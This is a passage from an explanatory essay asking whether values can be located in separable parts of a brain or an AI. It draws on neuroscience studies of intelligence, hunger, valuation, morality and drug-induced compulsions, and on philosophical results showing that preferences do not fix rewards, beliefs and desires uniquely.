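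A larger study, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022), reached a different result. Among its 227 patients, only those with frontal damage did worse than healthy people on fluid intelligence, especially if the damage was on the right. Patients' scores did not depend on whether, or how much, a lesion overlapped the multiple-demand network.

Part of the conflict may come from how the two groups measured damage. Woolgar and colleagues used the amount of the network that a patient had lost, whereas Cipolotti and colleagues used the percentage of the lesion that fell inside the network. A lesion of 100 cubic centimetres with 20 inside the network destroys five times as much of the network as a lesion of 5 with 4 inside, but the larger lesion scores 20 per cent on the second measure and the smaller one scores 80. Also, 153 of the 176 patients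 with usable scans had some damage to the network, which left only 23 for comparison. I therefore put less weight on the failure to find an effect of the network than on the positive finding about the right frontal lobe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole network matters equally.

Both studies imply that solving new problems depends on some parts of the brain much more than others, so general-purpose machinery can still have a location. Fodor had expected that general thinking would not map neatly onto brain regions. He was partly right, since the same regions seem to serve mathematics, logic and spatial puzzles, but thinking about other people's minds relies on a different network.

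General ability also explains some losses that look specialized. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* describes earlier studies of people with frontal lobe damage or disease who did badly at sorting cards when the sorting rule changed. After the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, these people did no worse than others. They still had trouble with multitasking, so the frontal lobes provide more than fluid intelligence.

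### Old parts in new combinations

Anderson thinks it is a mistake to look for a single function in each brain region. According to his theory of neural reuse, evolution and development repeatedly put existing circuits to new uses, often while the old uses continue. He reviewed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in eleven domains, including vision, emotion, language, mathematics and reasoning, and found that a typical region of the cortex was active in nine of them.

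If reading and arithmetic use largely the same regions, something else must distinguish them. Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2012), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, looked at which regions work together. They called two regions partners in a domain if both were active in the same task more often than chance would predict. They then compared pairs of domains on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). On average, regions overlapped by 0.60 and partnerships by only 0.09. In random networks of the same size, the figures were 0.50 and 0.14. The brain seems to reuse many of the same regions across domains but combine them differently in each.

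These figures probably overstate the sharing. Language areas and multiple-demand areas lie side by side in the frontal lobe, and their exact positions vary from person to person. When researchers average many brains together, two specialized areas can look like one versatile region. Fedorenko and colleagues therefore prefer to find each person's language areas first, with a short reading or listening task, and then test what else those areas do. With this method, the areas look much more specialized. Activity also doesn't prove that a region is needed. Scans often show both halves of the brain active during language, but language impairments come mostly from damage to the left half.

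Reuse also doesn't necessarily rule out modules. Anderson himself allows that a mind could have functional modules built from shared regions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports. The philosopher John Zerilli is more pessimistic, and argues that the brain's separable units have little in common with the modules psychologists have proposed.

Experiments on ferrets show how much a brain region's job can depend on its input. In work published in 2000, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the part of the brain that normally relays sound. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. When the researchers showed a light that only this rewired cortex could process, the animals responded as if they had seen it. Their vision through the rewired cortex was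 less sharp than normal, and its map of angles was less orderly, so the new input didn't fully determine how the cortex developed. The experiments count against the idea that genes alone fix what each area does, but not against specialization in adults, because the rewired cortex still specialized, in vision instead of hearing.

### Where neuroscientists now stand

Few neuroscientists would now describe the mind as wholly specialized or wholly general. Most accept that some brain areas are highly selective for things such as faces or language, and that some frontal and parietal areas serve many tasks. They disagree about how exclusive the selective areas are, and about whether high-level reasoning divides by subject at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2025 revision finds little evidence from brain damage for modules in high-level thought, and concludes that most cognitive systems occupy overlapping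 networks at best. Researchers disagree even about language. The publications listed by Fedorenko's laboratory include a review that treats the language network as a natural kind, and a reply to critics who hold that language is spread throughout the brain.

Recordings from mice suggest why both sides can find support. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory published recordings from more than 600,000 neurons in 279 areas of the mouse brain, made as mice took simple decisions about what they saw. Signals about the image appeared first in the classical visual areas, while signals related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. A researcher who could predict a mouse's next movement from activity in one area would therefore learn very little about where the brain had produced that movement.

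### Why do good scores go together?

People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well at mental rotation, arithmetic and remembering lists. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. They summarise it with a general factor, g, a single number that predicts part of a person's score on every test. A single general mechanism could explain these correlations, but they don't prove that one exists.

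Defenders of modules reply that the correlations could come from shared parts. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar point in 1916, and a little arithmetic shows how it works. Suppose that a score is the sum of the contributions of many small parts, and that the quality of each part varies from person to person independently of the others and by the same amount. If one test uses m parts, another uses n, and they have s in common, then

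correlation = s ÷ √(m × n)

Two tests that each use ten parts and share four of them will correlate at 0.4. If every pair of tests shares a few parts, all the correlations will be positive, even if no part is used in every test.

In *Fractionating Human Intelligence*, Hampshire, Highfield and colleagues (2012) reached a similar conclusion from brain imaging. In their simulations, g arose because each task recruited several distinct networks. This shows that g doesn't require a single general system, though one could still exist, since a part used by every test would also produce positive correlations. Even parts with nothing in common could vary together if good health or a good childhood improved them all. The positive manifold is therefore strong evidence against a mind of wholly independent specialists, but we can't tell from it what links them.

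### Why does practice stay where it is?

If all abilities drew on one mechanism that practice could strengthen, learning chess ought to help with mathematics. Psychologists call this kind of benefit far transfer. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have looked for it in studies of chess, music and memory training. In a 2017 review, they found that better-designed studies tended to show smaller benefits. Two years later, they and their colleagues combined the results of earlier meta-analyses. Training often improved performance on similar tasks, which is called near transfer, but the average effect on distant tasks fell to about zero once they allowed for placebo effects and the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

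A likely reason is that much of what people gain from practice is knowledge of particular patterns. William Chase and Herbert Simon showed in 1973 that a chess master who glanced at a position from a real game could rebuild much more of it than a beginner. When the pieces were placed at random, the master lost nearly all of this advantage, so years of chess had not improved the master's memory in general.

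This is compatible with the positive manifold, because correlations between abilities describe differences between people, while transfer is a change within one person. Houses with large kitchens tend to have large bathrooms, but extending the kitchen doesn't enlarge the bathroom. In the arithmetic above, two tests shared four of their ten parts. If practice at the first test improves only the six parts that the second doesn't use, the second score won't change, however strongly the two scores correlate across the population. An injury to the four shared parts would lower both scores.

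Schooling may improve some general ability that chess and memory games do not. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob concluded from a 2018 meta-analysis that each extra year of education raises intelligence test scores by about one to five points. However, a year of school also exercises reading, arithmetic, memory and sitting still for tests, so the gain could be the sum of many small improvements that each did little for other skills.

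## Are the values of people and animals kept in separate parts?

Most of the evidence about specialized and general machinery concerns abilities, such as recognising faces or solving puzzles. The desires of people and animals may be organised differently. A brain could do all its reasoning with shared machinery and still have a separate place for each desire.

### Turning hunger on

Hunger is the best evidence that a desire can have its own place in the brain. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, contains a group of cells called AgRP neurons, named after a protein they release. In *Rapid, reversible activation of AgRP neurons drives feeding behavior in mice*, Krashes, Koda and colleagues (2011) turned these cells on with a drug that otherwise does almost nothing. They used a virus to deliver the gene for an artificial receptor that responds to the drug. The mice were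 genetically modified so that only their AgRP neurons could produce the receptor.

The researchers injected the drug into 12 mice during the day, when mice normally eat little. The mice already had as much food as they wanted, but in the next half hour they ate nearly four times as much as controls. The controls included the same mice after a salt water injection, and littermates that received the virus but could not make the receptor, so neither the injection nor the virus explains the effect.

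The mice would also work for food. Krashes and colleagues required one nose poke for the first pellet, then four, then seven, and so on. Well-fed mice on the drug gave up at about the same number of pokes as mice that had eaten nothing for 24 hours. When the researchers took the food away, the mice ran about and dug for hours, often where food usually lay. This extra activity disappeared when there was food in the cage. The cells therefore trigger a flexible pursuit of food, which is closer to goal-directed behavior than to a reflex.

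*AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) describes mice that ate voraciously within minutes when researchers used light to activate just 800 AGRP neurons, or roughly one in every 90,000 neurons in a mouse's brain. The mice needed no training, and they did not drink. Hunger therefore does well on the tests for change and side effects, although the cells also lower the energy a mouse burns.

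Destroying the cells in adult mice makes them starve to death within days, but mice that lose the cells soon after birth eat almost normally. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* points out that some of the cells' connections form only about a week after birth, which may let a young brain develop another way to control feeding. Hunger therefore has a fairly definite place in the adult mouse brain, but apparently it could have developed elsewhere.

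Hunger also depends heavily on the rest of the brain. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* explains that these neurons send fibres to many distant regions. They normally fall quiet as soon as a mouse senses food. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers activated the neurons for an hour with no food present, then stopped and fed the mice. The mice ate nearly as much as they would have after a night without food, so some other part of the brain must keep the drive going while a mouse eats. Conflicts between drives seem to involve even more of the brain. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* reports that when mice had to choose between food and water, activity changed together across many regions.

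It is also debatable whether activating these cells changes what a mouse values. Mice given the drug twice a day for five days gained 4.6 grams, then lost it all within five days of the last dose, partly by eating less than usual. A driver whose fuel gauge is stuck on empty will keep stopping for petrol, even though his goals haven't changed. The mice may likewise have still wanted to eat when short of energy, while their brains responded as if they were starving.

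### Does the brain put a price on everything?

People also want things that evolution can hardly have supplied dedicated cells for, such as a bigger flat or a ticket to the opera, and they must weigh these against food and sleep. Many neuroeconomists, who study how brains make choices, think the brain does this by valuing all the options in a common currency. If a sandwich is worth 5 to someone and a concert is worth 8, she chooses the concert. In 2012 Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes, represents these values, because brain scans for different kinds of reward show overlapping activity there.

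Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, checked this against 206 brain-imaging studies with 3,857 participants. The rewards and penalties included money, drinks, pictures and social feedback. Two hundred of the studies found activity somewhere in the brain that rose with the value of an option or outcome. Of these, 56 per cent found it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and 72.5 per cent in the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. Some other regions, such as the anterior insula, responded to both large rewards and large penalties, which suggests that they track how much is at stake rather than how good it is. These percentages measure how consistently researchers found activity in the same place, not how strong the activity was or what else that place does.

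Even if the common-currency account is right, it doesn't imply that each value has its own location. In Shannon's chess program, the common currency corresponds to the total score for a position, which already combines the 9 points for a queen with everything else. Tampering with that total would disrupt every choice the program made without revealing how many points a queen is worth.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally computes such totals. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, overlaps with the ventromedial region and is the other main candidate for where the totals are located. Hayden and Niv accept that people can work out what things are worth when they need to, but think they usually choose in some simpler way. A person choosing between two flats might compare the rents, and consider size only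 if the rents are close, without ever working out what either flat is worth overall. Rules like this can lead people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible if each option has one fixed number.

Hayden and Niv also think that neuroscientists have been too quick to interpret brain activity as value. An attractive option draws attention and prepares the body to act, so a neuron that responds to attention or preparation will seem to respond to value. In an experiment that Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz published in 1999, neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. That looks more like a preference between two rewards than a value assigned to one of them. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If the neurons represent amounts of value, two offers of 0.05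 millilitres of juice should together produce the same activity as one offer of 0.10 millilitres. They knew of nobody who had tried this.

Their alternative is that animals learn directly what to do. Suppose four levers deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that becomes more likely to repeat whatever turned out better than expected, and less likely to repeat whatever turned out worse, may end up with these tendencies to pull each lever:

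0, 0, 1, 0

It always pulls the third lever, and no other lever is better. But these numbers don't show that the fourth lever is equally good, or that the second is better than the first. People sometimes behave as if they had learned this way. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options paid out more often, and which of two others brought fewer penalties. Later they tended to prefer the better penalty option to the worse paying option, although the paying option was clearly worth more.

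Some good evidence still supports the common-currency account. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a review sceptical of a common currency, describes a finding that one part of the ventromedial and orbitofrontal region tracks the rate at which people trade money for the sight of attractive faces. A region that merely identified the options wouldn't obviously track this rate. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* adds that electrical stimulation experiments have causally linked the values in the orbitofrontal cortex to choices.

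Experiments that remove or silence the orbitofrontal cortex give less support to the idea that value is located there. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silencing the medial part of the region left economic choices unchanged. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals don't need the region for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly, and suggest that it represents the structure of a task. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, several other regions also contain value signals, and interfering with those regions changes choices too. Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex may therefore influence a choice even if the value isn't located there. Similarly, Wang and Veitch could make a language model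 more truthful by editing attention heads picked at random.

Even if Hayden and Niv are right, animals could still have values in the sense of lasting dispositions. The lever-puller reliably favours more juice over less, but it has no number for juice that a surgeon could find and change. To make it favour something else, one would have to retrain what it does in each situation.

### Reward signals nearly everywhere

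Some researchers have looked for signs of reward across the whole brain instead of in a few likely regions. The Yale Daily News described a 2011 study in which Timothy Vickery, Marvin Chun and Daeyeol Lee scanned 24 people as they played simple games for money, such as rock-paper-scissors. Standard methods compare a region's activity after wins and losses. Vickery and his colleagues instead trained a computer program to recognise patterns of activity within each region. In one game, the program could distinguish wins from losses in 37 of 43 regions, compared with about eight for the standard methods.

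Michael Anderson, who proposed the theory of neural reuse, pointed out that the program did only slightly better than chance in individual regions. Vickery himself asked what the signals encoded. A player who has just won may feel pleased, remember an earlier win or start to plan the next move, and any of these could affect the signals.

Recordings from single neurons give much clearer signals but raise the same problem. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes an International Brain Laboratory experiment in which 139 mice turned a small wheel to bring an image to the centre of a screen. A correct turn earned them water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait. The researchers could tell which had happened from the next fifth of a second of activity in nearly any region they examined, often almost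 perfectly. But the mice also licked up the water, and much of the activity rose and fell in time with the licking, about ten times a second. The researchers suspect that movement explains more of the signal than reward does, and suggest repeating the experiment with mice that are no longer thirsty, which would make the same movements for a reward they no longer want.

Signals about the coming choice were sparser but also widespread. After the researchers allowed for what the mouse saw, about 4 per cent of neurons fired differently before a left turn than before a right turn. Some of the strongest signals were in the hindbrain and midbrain, far from the regions that neuroeconomists usually study. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that no small set of brain systems is solely responsible for the behaviour. But they can't determine from their recordings how much each region contributes, and they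 cite earlier experiments in which silencing a region with strong signals barely affected what animals did.

Brain-wide signals are therefore weaker evidence against localized values than they appear, because a region can carry a signal that it didn't produce. A small system could evaluate outcomes and send the results to the whole brain, perhaps so that every region can learn from them.

### Is morality everywhere in the brain, or nowhere?

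Moral values are a better comparison for an AI system's honesty than hunger or a taste for juice. In 2012 the psychologists Liane Young and James Dungan published a paper titled "Where in the brain is morality? Everywhere and maybe nowhere". Moral judgments involve brain regions that handle emotion, other people's thoughts and conflicts between responses, and none of these regions seems to deal only with morality.

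Most reviews since then have reached similar conclusions. *The default mode network and social understanding of others* describes how researchers stopped looking for regions dedicated to morality and began asking which general processes contribute to it. Pascual, Rodrigues and Gallardo-Pujol (2013), in *How does morality work in the brain?*, find that morality involves several circuits that overlap with those for other complex processes. Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues (2013), in *The neurobiology of moral sense*, come closest to the opposite view. They suggest that people have an innate moral sense and that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex may be its main centre. But they say this region integrates information from many others, and it also responds to money and drinks.

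These studies are mostly about moral judgment, though, and a person can judge well without being good. *Intelligence and Moral Development* quotes a list of what moral judgment requires, including an understanding of the action's consequences, the agent's thinking and the norms the action broke. These are all kinds of knowledge that a con artist also needs.

In an experiment published in 2010, Young and colleagues had people read stories such as one in which a woman puts powder in a friend's coffee, believing it is poison when it is really sugar. The researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt a region near the back of the right temporal lobe that helps people think about other people's beliefs. The participants then judged failed attempts to do harm somewhat more leniently. Disrupting the region clearly affected moral judgment, but the participants may have cared just as much about murder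 as before and only given less weight to what the woman believed.

### Good advice and bad conduct

Brain damage can alter conduct as well as judgment. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described E.V.R., a patient who had been a successful accountant. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumour and with it much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex. His intelligence remained well above average, but he lost jobs, went bankrupt in a venture others had warned him against, and divorced twice. In later tests he proposed sensible solutions to social problems and reasoned about moral dilemmas at least as well as most adults.

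E.V.R. therefore knew how to behave but didn't act on that knowledge. His injury seems to have damaged his ability to turn preferences of any kind into sensible decisions, because he could also spend hours deciding where to eat dinner, which has little to do with morality. *Economic and social values in the brain* lists apathy, poor judgment and indecision among the usual results of trouble in this region. He may have cared about his family and his savings as much as ever, so his behavior doesn't show that he had lost his values.

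Damage early in life can have worse effects. In 1999 Damasio's group described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Both lied and stole and seemed to feel little guilt, although their general intelligence was normal. Unlike E.V.R., they also reasoned about moral dilemmas as young children do, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. This suggests that people need the region to acquire moral understanding, and perhaps moral values, but can retain the understanding without it. Hunger shows the opposite pattern, since mice survive losing their AgRP neurons soon after birth but die if they lose them later. However, the study described only two patients, and a child who is hard to raise may also be brought up differently.

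Other patients with ventromedial damage have unusual moral opinions. Michael Koenigs, Young and colleagues reported in 2007 that six of them were more willing than other people to approve of painful sacrifices, such as smothering a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group in hiding. They answered much like everyone else when a dilemma did not involve causing such a harm for a greater good. In another study, by Koenigs and Daniel Tranel, patients with similar damage rejected unfair offers of money more often than healthy people did, even though refusing left them with nothing. An injury that removed a single value, or emotion in general, would be unlikely to produce both results.

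### Gambling as a side effect

Drugs can also change what people pursue. Parkinson's disease kills cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward. Doctors often treat the disease with dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine, and some patients on these drugs begin to gamble compulsively. According to *The role of dopamine in risk taking*, between 1.7 and 6.1 per cent of people with Parkinson's become pathological gamblers, compared with about 0.9 to 2.5 per cent of the public. These higher rates are especially surprising because people with the disease have a reputation for being cautious, punctual and averse to novelty.

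Gambling is only one of the effects. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, about 45 per cent of patients reported at least one compulsive behaviour:

| Behaviour | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Binge eating | 23.2% |
| Compulsive shopping | 15.1% |
| Excessive devotion to hobbies | 14.7% |
| Hypersexuality | 11.7% |
| Compulsive use of Parkinson's medication | 9.4% |
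| Pathological gambling | 4.2% |

All of these were more common among patients taking dopamine agonists than among those who had never taken them, and most were also more common than among patients who had stopped. Estimates of how many patients have any such disorder range from 2.6 to 34.8 per cent in the studies reviewed in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021). A 2010 study of 3,090 patients by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found such disorders in 17.1 per cent of patients on dopamine agonists and 6.9 per cent of the others.

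The drugs can affect shopping, food and sex as well as gambling, so they don't seem to act on a part of the brain that contains a person's attitude to gambling. These effects appear in only some patients, and the risk is greater for those who developed Parkinson's young, have a personal or family history of addiction, or were already relatively impulsive. The drugs may therefore strengthen tendencies that differ from person to person.

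It is less clear whether the patients' values change. Pirritano, Plastino and colleagues (2014), in *Gambling Disorder during Dopamine Replacement Treatment in Parkinson's Disease*, cite a definition of gambling disorder as a failure to resist gambling impulses despite severe consequences. Someone could meet it because he wants to gamble much more than he used to, or because he can no longer resist something he always found mildly tempting. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* concludes that the brain's reward and inhibition systems are both involved. One way to tell the cases apart would be to offer a patient a scheme that bars him from every casino. If he signs up gladly, his impulses are probably overriding his values. If he refuses because he now thinks gambling is worth the losses, his values have changed.

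### Are honest people honest everywhere?

If honesty came from one part of the mind, we might expect a person who is honest in one situation to be honest in others. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested this on nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren. They let children mark their own tests after secretly recording the original answers, gave them puzzles containing coins that they could pocket, and asked them questions that invited a flattering lie. Children who cheated in one way were only slightly more likely to cheat in another. The average correlation between different kinds of test was a little over 0.2. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was a collection of habits tied to particular situations rather than a single trait.

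Later psychologists objected that one act is a poor measure of anybody's character, just as one question is a poor measure of mathematical ability. If every pair of tests correlates at r, and we add up k tests to get a total, then two such totals will correlate at

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.2 and each total covers ten tests, this comes to 2 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.71. So we can use the same data to predict fairly well how honest a child will be over ten occasions, but not whether she will cheat on a particular one.

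Low correlations between situations don't show that honesty has many separate parts, either, because differences in belief and in other desires can make conduct inconsistent even when the value behind it is the same. Two children may care equally about not harming others, but one may think that copying an answer harms nobody. Another child may be desperate for good marks and indifferent to money, so only the marking test tempts her.

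Bad character looks much more unified in questionnaires. In 2018 Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler published four studies of more than 2,500 people, covering nine unpleasant traits, including narcissism, psychopathy, sadism, spitefulness and a willingness to manipulate others. People who scored high on one trait tended to score high on the rest. The researchers summarised this pattern with a general factor, D, much as psychologists use g for mental ability. They interpret D as a tendency to put one's own benefit first, at other people's expense or even with the aim of hurting them, together with beliefs that justify doing so.

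This conflicts less with Hartshorne and May than it seems to. People answering a questionnaire describe themselves over many occasions, which has the same effect as adding up many tests. The questionnaire format also raises the correlation between answers somewhat, because someone willing to admit to spite may also be willing to admit to vanity.

D is as limited as g as evidence about location. The nine traits could come from one selfish disposition, or they could share several smaller ones, such as indifference to others' pain and a sense of being owed something. We also can't tell from D whether someone who learned to be less spiteful would become less vain.

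## Can values be separated from beliefs and skills even in principle?

Whether a child cheats depends on her beliefs and skills as well as her values, so looking for the part of a mind that holds its values assumes that the three can be separated. Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that this division isn't simply a fact about the mind that we can discover.

### Coffee in the morning

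In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what a person wants from their behaviour. It searches for a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, that would explain what the person does. Most such programs assume that people choose the best action, apart from random error. But people also make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a program could infer without assuming anything about how rational people are.

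A person can be described as a pair made up of a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function represents what the person wants. The planner, which includes all of the person's skills and biases, turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. A pair fits the person if p(R) is the policy they actually follow.

Suppose Nadia always drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. At least three pairs fit her:

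| Planner | Reward for coffee, then tea, in the morning | Reward for coffee, then tea, in the evening | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the highest reward |
| Perverse | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Ignores rewards and follows a fixed rule: coffee in the morning, tea in the evening |

Watching Nadia for longer won't show which of the three pairs is right, because all three predict the same behavior in every situation she could be in. Every possible reward function fits her behavior, since any of them can be paired with an indifferent planner, which acts as she does whatever the reward.

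The choice matters to anyone who wants to help her, because a robot that acted on the perverse pair would bring her tea at breakfast. Armstrong and Mindermann also borrow a theorem about how badly such a robot could do. The robot's regret is the gap between the best result it could have achieved and the result it did achieve. Whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function that Nadia's behaviour can't rule out.

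### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists who face several explanations of the same data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Applying a planner to its reward function gives the policy. A program for any pair that fits is therefore nearly a program for the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
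2. A program for the policy needs only a short addition to become the indifferent pair: "ignore all rewards and do this".
3. So the indifferent pair is about as simple as any pair that fits.

Another equally simple pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which implies that a man who slips on the ice wanted to slip.

A sensible pair has to contain more information, because it must record which actions were mistakes and how large they were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair for these people would have to include the size of the effect for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible pairs are therefore more complex than the silly ones, but they don't prove it. Their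 case against simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra characters of code. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who wants R from one who wants the exact opposite.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair was a single character, but they would first need to know which pair was sensible. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

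### What else could settle it?

People often agree about what others want. When a man slips, for example, nobody thinks he wanted to. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A program can't learn these assumptions from observation alone, but if it had them, it could learn the rest from data.

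The meaning of "want" may partly settle what a person values. If wanting something means being disposed to bring it about, then Nadia wants coffee in the morning, and the perverse pair depends on misusing the word. But this definition doesn't settle cases where a generally competent person may be making a systematic mistake. A man who buys a lottery ticket every week may do so because he enjoys a few days of hope, or because he has no idea how bad the odds are.

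An observer could also look at the algorithm that produces an agent's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker hand in which Alice has a full house and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. These explanations involve different algorithms, so an observer who could read Alice's algorithm could tell which was true. But the observer would need to know which quantity in the algorithm was her estimate of her chance of winning, and nothing in a brain or a trained network is labelled.

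The ambiguity implies little about whether a system has separate parts, as Shannon's chess program shows. If a programmer reversed every sign in the scoring formula and also set the look-ahead to select low scores instead of high ones, the program would play exactly the same moves. The reversal changes only the notation, and in both versions the formula is a separate part that somebody could edit.

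### Trading belief against desire

Even a perfectly rational person's choices may leave it unclear what they believe and what they want. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed this in his book *The Logic of Decision*, using a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker.

In Jeffrey's theory, a person assigns each proposition A a probability P(A) and a desirability V(A), which measures how welcome the news of A would be. If A can come true in several ways, its desirability is their average, weighted by how likely each one is. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, points out that desirabilities therefore depend on beliefs. Suppose an offer from one firm is worth 10 to someone and an offer from another is worth 4. If the two are equally likely, the news that exactly one of the firms has made an offer is worth 7. If the better firm then cuts its hiring, so that the offer is three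 times as likely to come from the other, the same news is worth only 5.5, even though the person wants each job as much as before.

Jeffrey and Bolker found that one can replace P and V with a different pair without changing any preference:

P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) ÷ (cV(A) + d)

The numbers a, b, c and d must meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be greater than 0, or the ranking could reverse. Second, cV(A) + d must be positive for every proposition A with some chance of being true, which keeps the probabilities positive. Third, cV(T) + d must equal 1, where T is a proposition certain to be true, so that the probabilities still add to 1.

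Suppose Omar is waiting to hear about a job, and that a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5.

| News | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He gets the job | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| He doesn't | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Either he does or he doesn't | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first Omar thinks his chances are even, and an offer would please him as much as a rejection would upset him. The second is fairly confident of getting the job, but rejection would be three times as bad for him as an offer would be good. Both prefer news of an offer to no news, and no news to news of a rejection. With a, b and d as they are, any c between −1 and 1 meets the conditions. So Omar's preferences are compatible with his thinking that he has a 1 per cent chance of the job, or a 99 per cent chance.

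It is easy to preserve a ranking of three items, but the method works for any number. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, explains why in *Probability is real and value is complex*. Multiply each event's probability by its desirability and call the result Q. Like probabilities, the Q values of mutually exclusive events add up. One can therefore draw each event as an arrow on a graph, with P along the horizontal axis and Q up the vertical, and its desirability is the arrow's slope. In these terms the transformation is simply

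P′ = dP + cQ

Q′ = bP + aQ

This stretches and tilts the whole graph, but the arrows stay in the same order around the origin, so a steeper arrow still represents a better event.

In Demski's example, a traveller at a fork in the road thinks two worlds equally likely. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left to a swamp (−0.5). Going left is worth 0.25 on average and going right −0.25, so she goes left. If we apply the transformation we used for Omar, the two paths are worth about 0.22 and −0.29, and she still goes left. But she now oddly treats her own choice as evidence about which world she is in. She thinks she is probably in Left World if she goes left (a chance of 2 in 3) and probably in Right World if she goes right (5 in 7).

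That looks like a good reason to reject the transformed beliefs. Assuming that the traveller regards her choice as unconnected with the geography would rule them out. Demski agrees that the correlation is weird, but thinks it is cheating to exclude it by adopting different axioms, such as those of the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage's framework also has a similar problem. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that his axioms don't imply that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world, and that without this assumption, infinitely many sets of probabilities fit the same preferences.

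House insurance shows why the assumption matters. Suppose a man pays £150 to insure himself against a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £100,000 in a house fire, which is an expected loss of £100. He would buy the same policy whether he believes a fire is 50% more likely than it is, or knows the odds and thinks a pound would be worth 50% more to him if his house burned down.

The Jeffrey-Bolker ambiguity disappears if some prospects are good without limit and others bad without limit. Any c other than 0 would then make some probability negative, so c must be 0, and the probabilities can't change. Bolker (1998), in notes for a talk also called *The Logic of Decision*, calls this "classic" uniqueness and the looser kind "weird". But probably nobody's desires are unlimited in both directions, so the weird case is likely the usual one.

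The mathematics shows that a ranking of events doesn't determine either probability or utility. This is weaker than Demski's conclusion that the two are "inextricably intertwined, and meaningless in isolation", because there may be other evidence. For example, one could ask Omar what he thinks his chances are. Two computer programs could store the two versions of Omar's table and make identical choices, and a programmer could find out which was which by printing their memory.

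In a later comment that matters more for where values are located, Demski suggests that an agent could estimate how good each event would be without having a utility function anywhere that these are estimates of. Each estimate would combine what the agent believed with what it cared about, as the 7 for a job offer did. Like the lever-puller in Hayden and Niv's account of choice, such an agent would have values but no list of basic values that somebody could edit.

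### Can a network lose one belief?

Looking inside an AI will help separate its values from its beliefs only if something in it corresponds to a particular belief or desire. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks contain nothing that does.

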